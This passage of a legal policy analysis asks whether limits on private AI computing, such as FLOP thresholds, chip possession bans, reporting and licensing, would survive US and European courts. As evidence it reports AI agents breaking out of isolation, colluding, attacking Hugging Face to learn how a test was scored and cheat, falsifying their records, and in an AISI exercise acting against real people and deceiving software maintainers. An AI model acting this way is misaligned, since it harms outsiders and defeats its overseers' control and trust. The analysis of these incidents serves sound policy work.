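Cloud computing would help the government most on the question of whether buyers have a substitute for owning chips. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and steering them to remote access, which would keep the chips in a few buildings while people continue to use them. This is similar to an official asking whether a weaker acid would do the job. Remote access is a poorer substitute for people who have confidential data or don't want a large company to control their access. It also leaves the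 question of expression open because, unlike plutonium, chips are used to produce text, including by customers who train or run language models through the cloud.

### A threshold that drifts

The link between threshold and harm is the feature in the table that most clearly separates chips from nuclear material. Plutonium behaves as it did in 1946. A better bomb design may need somewhat less of it, but no design would work with a thousandth as much. A training threshold isn't tied to a fixed quantity in this way, because developers keep finding ways to produce equally capable models with less computing.

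Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than eighteen months later another did it for 0.04 cents. The 13-fold figure, though often quoted as the speed of AI progress, measures the fall in the price of using AI. That fall reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better software, and it doesn't show how much computing a developer needs to train a model.

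Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated an improvement of roughly two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Barnett works. The paper examined the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing and found improvements of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on the averaging method.

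If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes T operations to train today will take T ÷ gᵗ operations after t years. The table applies this to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP over three years. The times assume sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The last column shows how much a regulator would have to cut the threshold every three months to keep covering the same abilities.

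| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over three years | FLOP needed for an ability that takes 10^25 today | Time on sixteen H100s | Quarterly cut in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6 years | 16% |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 22 months | 24% |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^22 | 18 days | 44% |
| 50 times | 125,000 times | 8 × 10^19 | 3½ hours | 62% |

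If the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold each year, which is the best guess, a threshold still at 10^25 FLOP in 2029 would miss every model weaker than one that would take 10^28 FLOP to train today. That is about a hundred times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs have probably now passed. To keep the threshold's original coverage, the regulator would have to lower it to 10^22 FLOP. A single H100 could perform that much computation in under ten months, so a rule written for a handful of companies would by then apply to individuals.

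Epoch AI calls the evidence for these figures shoddy, partly because developers seldom publish how much computing they used. The gains may also be smaller for small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs by retraining them, and finds that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison, the newer design was 6 times as efficient as the older one in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, the 18-day figure for the private owner is too short. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the sizes that regulators care about.

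Small developers can also use distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training computation. Someone who distills a good open-weight model might therefore produce a capable model while staying far below any threshold. Nuclear law has no equivalent problem, because studying existing plutonium does not produce more of it.

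If AI systems take over more of the research, the rate of efficiency gains could change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. It did in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against treating that as a probability. The largest uncertainty was how fast AI systems are becoming more efficient to run. A training threshold depends instead on gains in training efficiency, which are also poorly known. If a regulator lowered the threshold each year to match expected tenfold gains, but the true gains were threefold, the limit would be 37 times stricter than intended after three years.

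### Should the number go up or down?

Some experts want to raise the EU's threshold, even if efficiency is improving fast, because the largest training runs keep growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about fivefold a year, which would make the largest runs about 125 times bigger after three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more companies that are well behind the leaders.

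Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the rule. If the law is meant to monitor whatever is newest and least understood, the threshold should rise with the largest runs. If it is meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of private hands, the threshold has to fall as that ability becomes easier to produce. A government that gave both reasons for a single number would have trouble justifying that number to a judge.

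Existing procedures are too slow for either task. American officials must review the list of select agents at least every two years, and in two years a training threshold could become a hundred times too high. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for automatic changes. The draft treaty on superintelligence would instead keep thresholds from going out of date as quickly by restricting research into better training methods, but this would also restrict speech. Sastry and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of accepting that limits on computing may only delay the spread of an ability, and using the delay to prepare for it. A court that adopted this view would have to weigh the loss to owners against a few years of protection.

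### Running a finished model

All these thresholds concern training, and today a limit of 10^25 FLOP does not affect a small private machine. But inference mainly requires enough memory to hold the finished model. The best open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes and fit on thirteen H100s with little room to spare. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes, but that would be enough if the owner stored each weight in half as many bits, usually with some loss of quality.

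Less capable models need far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that, by several measures, the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading systems. If that gap persists, an ability that first appears in a large data centre will reach home computers about a year later. A rule to stop private individuals from running such models would have to cover gaming computers as well as clusters, so it would affect millions of people whom a rule on training would not.

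A limit on inference would also be more intrusive than a limit on training. Inspectors can enforce a training limit by watching a few large sites, but Barnett describes only two ways to enforce an inference limit, which are checking what people do with their models and restricting chips to approved models. The first is surveillance of what people write and ask, and the second resembles a list of permitted books. Neither has a close parallel in the rules on plutonium or acid, which let inspectors learn what someone has without learning what they think.

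The unit of measurement would also have to change. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated from chip sales that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Memory and the connections between chips matter more for inference than FLOP alone. The draft treaty partly allows for this by limiting a cluster's total memory as well as its speed.

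Once a model's weights are public, they behave more like a pathogen than like uranium. Anyone can copy them without reducing the original, and a complete inventory doesn't prove that nobody has taken a copy. Sastry and colleagues point out that a bomb design is of little use without the material, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has already avoided the most expensive step. The select agent rules are a discouraging precedent, because they work best for organisms such as smallpox that exist almost nowhere outside laboratories.

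### Which precedent fits which rule

Under a reporting rule, developers would have to tell the government what they were doing but could carry on without waiting for permission. The closest match is Britain's law on dangerous pathogens, which places the same requirement on laboratories. The comparison doesn't depend much on where the threshold is set, because a developer wrongly included loses some time and confidentiality but keeps its chips and research.

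Europe's rules on explosives precursors are the best model for a customer-identity rule. Cloud companies could check customers and report suspicious orders, as sellers of strong acids do. Unlike a chemical shop, they can also cut a customer off after the sale. A developer might evade the checks by splitting a training run between providers, as attackers have split chemical orders between addresses.

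The nuclear precedent is useful for the licensing rule if the government licenses large clusters as it does enrichment plants, with duties that increase with size. A permit for each training run more closely resembles the select agent rules, which require laboratories to get separate approval for a few experiments that could make an organism more dangerous. In both cases, officials would judge research before anyone knew the result. But the select agent rules define those experiments by what they might produce, whereas a FLOP threshold identifies training runs only by how much computation they use.

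The draft treaty's possession ban resembles the EU's ban on strong precursors more than nuclear law. Both bans apply to ordinary people whose purposes are mostly harmless, and both leave them a weaker version of the product. But the EU exempts anyone with a professional need, offers licences for some substances in some countries, and sets its limits as percentages, whose meaning doesn't change over time. The treaty would let a university keep a cluster of more than sixteen chips only in a monitored facility, and the sixteen-chip limit would protect against less each year unless governments lowered it or succeeded in slowing the research.

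## Which limits on computing would pass the tests?

The reporting rule is the lightest of the four sample rules and the possession ban is the heaviest, but American courts would not necessarily review the ban more strictly. A federal cap on chips mainly limits property, so it would normally face only rational basis review. A duty to publish a safety plan compels speech, so it could face intermediate or even strict scrutiny. European judges would find the ban harder to accept than the reporting rule, because it burdens owners more and there are more milder rules that could replace it. In both systems, much would depend on what evidence the government could file and whose conduct it concerned.

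### What a government could file in December 2026

The most detailed evidence concerns a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI meant the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Some recognised that this was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done.

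A challenger would question how independent the investigation was. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no fee but used free credits for roughly $400,000 worth of AI services. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A court would probably accept the main facts, since OpenAI does not deny that the attack happened.

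The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainers, but a human reviewer stopped the attempt. AISI found no real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the public would not normally have access to the models in that state.

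At first, AISI could not tell whether the agent believed its targets were real. It later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026).

The newest evidence is harder for a court to use. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so a government that relied on the discoveries would have to show a judge secret evidence. The companies also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. Three US agencies had said on 2 December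 that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out. Both descriptions could be true, since a serious weakness may take time to exploit.

Public evidence on biological misuse is thinner. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added protections to a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon, but neither had shown that it would. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins, though further training by a user might undo it. This finding does not show that anyone has used such a model in an attack.

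On this evidence, a court would probably accept that AI agents sometimes attack outsiders without being told to, and that this danger is not merely conjectural. But nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents, so mass killing by AI agents is still a prediction.

### Whose conduct the evidence concerns

All of the AI systems in the July incidents and the cryptographic research came from leading laboratories. One of the incidents happened at a government institute, which a limit on *private* computing would not have covered. AISI concluded that harm can arise when capable agents exceed their authority inside research organisations, and not only when people misuse public models. None of this evidence involves an owner of sixteen or seventeen chips. It gives much more direct support to requiring large developers to report what happens in their tests than to banning what other people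 keep at home.

The government's best reply is that other people will soon have similar models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model OpenAI released in December 2025. If the gap holds, private individuals could be running models in 2027 that are as skilled as those in the July incidents.

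That reply is persuasive about skill, although AISI did not measure how often the open models exceed their instructions. It gives weaker support to the possession ban, because the ban would leave every owner with enough chips to run a downloaded model. The spread of open-weight models therefore supports restricting the release of weights or monitoring how people use them, and both would raise harder questions about speech and privacy. To justify the ban, the government would need evidence that a small group could train a dangerous model itself.

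### Would a milder measure do?

A challenger to the possession ban could propose at least six alternatives. Their value depends on which harm the government wants to prevent, so the table compares them with the ban for three harms.

| Measure | A laboratory's agents attack outsiders | A private group trains a dangerous model | Someone misuses a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps prevent a repeat | No, if it covers only large developers | No |
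| Liability | Deters companies that can pay | Weak deterrent | Weak deterrent |
| Safeguards on models | Partly | No | Little, since users can remove them |
| DNA synthesis screening | No | Only for biological attacks | Only for biological attacks |
| Customer identification | No | Only in the cloud | Only in the cloud |
| Controls at chip manufacture | No | Yes, for new chips | Little |
| Possession ban | No | Yes, above sixteen chips | No, if sixteen chips can run it |

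Incident reporting lets regulators learn from small failures before a large one happens. The July incidents fit this purpose well because they revealed a problem and caused no known deaths. Reporting would not help if the first serious incident were a catastrophe, and someone planning an attack would not file a report.

Liability also works mostly after the event. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The prospect of such suits gives large companies a reason to be careful. But nobody could pay damages for millions of deaths, and a hobbyist could not pay even for a much smaller disaster. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful about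 suing to stop a disaster before it happens. American legislators have also been slow to strengthen liability. California's SB 53 passed only after losing its liability provisions, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make suing developers easier, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

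Safeguards on models are the mildest option for the public, because most users never notice them. In September 2026, OpenAI decided to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). AISI had turned off the filters in its incident, so the incident does not prove that filters fail. But in February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that gets past the best-defended systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also points out that no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the weights.

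DNA synthesis screening can stop a biological attacker who never used AI, which no limit on computing can do, although it does nothing about hacking or loss of control. A government that restricted private computers because of biological weapons, without first making DNA suppliers' voluntary screening compulsory, would struggle to argue that it had tried the obvious alternative. Massachusetts lost *McCullen* because it similarly failed to show that it had tried alternatives.

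Customer identification would reveal who was renting enough chips for a large training run. It would miss people who owned their hardware and customers who lied convincingly. Europe's experience with explosives precursors also suggests that some attackers will give their real names.

Controls at the point of manufacture come closest to replacing the ban. Very few factories make advanced chips, and Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips there than to find those already sold. A government could require makers to register each chip, or to sell large quantities only to monitored data centres, without entering anyone's home. The main gap is the chips people already own. Li estimates that world computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued, today's chips would make up about 6% of the total after three years (1 ÷ 2.6³). Barnett argues, however, that the absolute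 quantity matters more than the share, because a hidden cluster is dangerous if it is big enough, and better training methods make old chips more useful.

Replacing the affected encryption would remedy the cryptographic weaknesses without restricting anyone's computing. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, and the US government has urged others to hurry.

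A judge would compare the ban with a combination of these measures, since a government can adopt several at once. No combination would be quite as effective against a private group that trained a dangerous model on chips it already owned. Under strict scrutiny, the government might therefore win the argument about alternatives if it first proved the danger was real. The European test is more flexible, because a court would ask whether the milder measures would unacceptably compromise the aim. The measures probably would not, as long as sixteen chips would need decades to complete a large training run.

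### Recent lawsuits over AI laws

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the most prominent challenges. In December 2025 it sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the lenient *Zauderer* test, which courts use for some requirements to disclose plain facts. His reason was that the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, according to an extract from his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

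xAI lost that round partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as the judge put it in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

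In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law on AI systems that help decide who gets jobs, housing or credit. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law should face strict scrutiny, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also raised claims about interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Three days later a judge suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). The suspension did not settle whether the law was constitutional. Colorado has since replaced it with a disclosure law due to take effect in January 2027,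 according to the news aggregator PulseAugur.

The Justice Department argued alongside xAI that Colorado was infringing developers' First Amendment rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. If a later administration required a federal licence for training, a company challenging the requirement could quote that argument against the department.

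Two other cases involved AI images. xAI challenged Minnesota's law against apps that make fake nude pictures, and a court ruled against the company. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticised the law as not narrowly tailored, and objected that the court had treated a delay of almost three months in suing as a sign that the harm was not urgent. A chip owner with 120 days to move a cluster could not wait that long to sue. In Montana, a federal judge ruled that the state could not enforce its law on AI-generated political images against a former legislator and his political committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*).

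None of these cases concerned a limit on hardware. No developer is known to have sued over SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, the state laws most similar to the reporting rule.

### The reporting rule

The table gives the likely result for each sample rule. The last column applies only if Montana or one of its agencies or cities adopted the rule, because the state's Right to Compute Act does not limit federal law.

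| Rule | European courts | US courts, for a federal rule | Montana's act, for a state or local rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Very likely upheld | Probably upheld if it asks for facts | Probably upheld |
| Customer-identity rule | Probably upheld if reports are selective | Probably upheld | Uncertain |
| Licence for a large cluster | Probably upheld | Probably upheld | Probably struck down for now |
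| Permit for a training run | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably struck down |
| Possession ban at sixteen chips | Uncertain | Upheld as a property rule, uncertain if it burdens speech | Almost certainly struck down |

The reporting rule is strongest at the necessity step, because the only obvious milder measure is voluntary disclosure, and the July incidents show the limits of relying on that. OpenAI invited METR's investigators in, set their scope and controlled what they could publish. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its drafting decisions. A legal duty would remove that pressure. European judges would readily accept the rule, provided that companies could keep trade secrets and security details confidential.

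The First Amendment is the main risk. According to Lawfare, courts by default apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel specific speech, but apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech. In *X Corp v Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and ruled for the company. The court thought the law forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. An incident report mostly contains facts, but a safety plan includes the developer's own view of which dangers are serious. The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 should show how much that difference matters.

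Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring a factual report to a regulator and a short public summary, and by letting developers describe their safety plans in their own words. They should also define incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Most of its categories require death, injury or other catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. A developer could argue that an attack like the one in July fell outside the definition.

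METR's list of what investigators should establish, summarised by The Decoder, includes which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the cause lay in training. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so the law could require basic facts within days and the rest later. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the Illinois law with those of California and New York.

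Montana's act would probably not stop a state reporting rule, because an owner who has to report an incident can still use the equipment. But federal law might override a state rule before anyone could test it. A draft House bill of June 2026 would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

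### The customer-identity rule

A rule that relied on cloud companies' existing billing records would be only slightly intrusive. It would be easiest to defend for very large customers and for foreign organisations, which have no First Amendment rights abroad. The evidence for it is weak because none of the incidents involved an anonymous cloud customer, so the government would have to rely on what such customers might do. European courts would probably find that enough to justify a selective duty like the one on sellers of strong acids. They would be much less tolerant if every customer's records went to the security services, as in *Podchasov*.

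American law gives customers little protection for the records companies hold about them. In *United States v Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment right to keep their bank records from the government. *Carpenter v United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A list of chip-hours looks more like a bank statement, while a log of what a customer asked a model looks more like location data. Companies have their own Fourth Amendment rights. In *Los Angeles v Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

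A well-drafted rule would therefore limit routine reports to the customer's identity and the quantity of computing used, require a court order for anything about content, and set a date for deleting the records. It would also need a way to add up one customer's use across several providers, or customers could evade it by splitting a job among them. In Montana, the outcome would depend on whether a judge thought an identity check restricted the use of computing at all. If the judge thought it did, a city or agency would struggle to prove that the check was demonstrably necessary.

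### The licensing rule

Requiring a permit to run a large data centre would probably survive a legal challenge in Europe, and under US federal law if Congress clearly authorised it. Requiring a permit for each training run is legally riskier, because in the United States it might count as a prior restraint on speech.

The July incidents also suggest that a permit before training would come too early, because the agents caused trouble during tests of finished or nearly finished models. AISI blamed open internet access and the lack of monitoring designed for the test, among other things, and has changed both. A site licence could require similar precautions from any laboratory that tests powerful agents. It would fit the evidence better than a FLOP threshold, and officials would not have to judge anyone's research. It should also cover government laboratories, since one of the incidents happened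 at a government body.

Existing or proposed federal powers may be worse for developers than a published licence. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported that an ethics watchdog sued in September 2026 for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported that a bipartisan bill introduced in July, which cited the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm. An order against one named system would resemble the order against Bank Mellat, so the system's owner would have a strong claim to notice and a hearing, usually before the order, or promptly afterwards in an emergency.

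A Montana agency would struggle to justify requiring licences for large computing clusters, because the state has not first tried a reporting rule. Reports of repeated incidents at similar sites could change that.

### The possession ban

The best argument for the ban is that waiting may make it impossible. Barnett rates widespread chip ownership as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible. He recommends acting early to keep the option of stricter control. A government could add that it would be too late to collect the hardware once someone had shown that a small cluster was enough. The European court in *Pfizer* accepted similar reasoning about antibiotic resistance, which is almost impossible to undo.

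But *Pfizer* also required a thorough scientific assessment, and the evidence about small owners is missing. A government might rely on the firearms case, in which the Luxembourg court accepted studies of guns in general. An EU ban could survive if the court similarly treated incidents at large laboratories as evidence about AI hardware in general, but it would probably fail if the court asked for evidence about clusters of sixteen to a hundred chips. A British court that followed Lord Sumption's approach in *Bank Mellat* would probably ask for evidence about clusters of that size.

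A federal ban would probably survive a property challenge in the United States, although some owners might win compensation. A free-speech challenge is harder to predict, because *TikTok* did not decide when a rule like this needs closer review. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the government could cite the deference judges give to Congress's predictions, while the owner could cite the lack of any incident involving a private cluster. A Montana ban would have to be demonstrably necessary, and the state probably could not prove that today.

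The simplest improvement would be to raise the limit, for example to a hundred H100s. On the same assumptions as before, a hundred H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so they would still need about eight years to reach the EU's threshold. A limit at that level would affect fewer owners and be easier to enforce, because the drafters of the sixteen-chip treaty think smaller clusters may be quite hard to find. Legislators could also let existing owners keep registered clusters and apply the limit only to new purchases, as the firearms directive allowed. With these changes the rule would be more like a licence with controls on sale than a ban, and it would probably have the best chance of passing the tests in that form.

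### Features that improve a rule's chances

Privacy is easiest to protect when officials count hardware and computing time without looking at the work itself. Enforcement inside homes would be far more intrusive. In *Camara v Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that housing inspectors normally need a warrant if the occupant refuses entry. In *Kyllo v United States* (2001), it held that police needed a warrant even to point a heat sensor at a house where they suspected someone was growing marijuana under lamps. Sixteen H100s also give off a lot of heat, so the ruling could restrict how police look for them in homes. A ban that inspectors could enforce only by searching homes would prevent less harm than its terms suggest, which would count against it in the overall balance.

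Exemptions for small holders and researchers help at the necessity step, as they do in the nuclear rules, but they can also weaken the case for a limit. In *O Centro*, the exemption for peyote undermined the claim that no exceptions were possible, and in the New York church case the favourable treatment of shops helped to defeat the limits. Exemptions are safest when they are based on the reason for the rule. For example, a university could keep a larger cluster if it accepted inspections and security conditions, but a film studio would not be exempt just because its industry mattered to the economy.

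Appeal rights matter most when an official decides individual cases. An applicant needs published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and quick access to a court, and should see at least a summary of any secret evidence. Mark and Scher expect fair-procedure requirements to raise few constitutional problems, but they advise legislators to specify what a laboratory becomes entitled to and when. If a developer has met every condition and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, a late refusal will be harder to defend than an early one. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI, so a regulator could need emergency powers that expire unless it completes the normal procedure.

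Expiry dates and periodic reviews are especially useful for limits on computing because any threshold goes out of date quickly. A two-year limit would force the government to return with new evidence, and a review published some months before expiry would give owners findings to challenge. But a useful law can also lapse because one senator objects, as the American chemical security programme did. To avoid that, legislators could keep a reporting duty in force indefinitely and let only the heavier restrictions expire. They could also specify in advance which findings would justify renewal, such as a demonstration that a model trained on a hundred chips could do what only a leading laboratory's models can do now.
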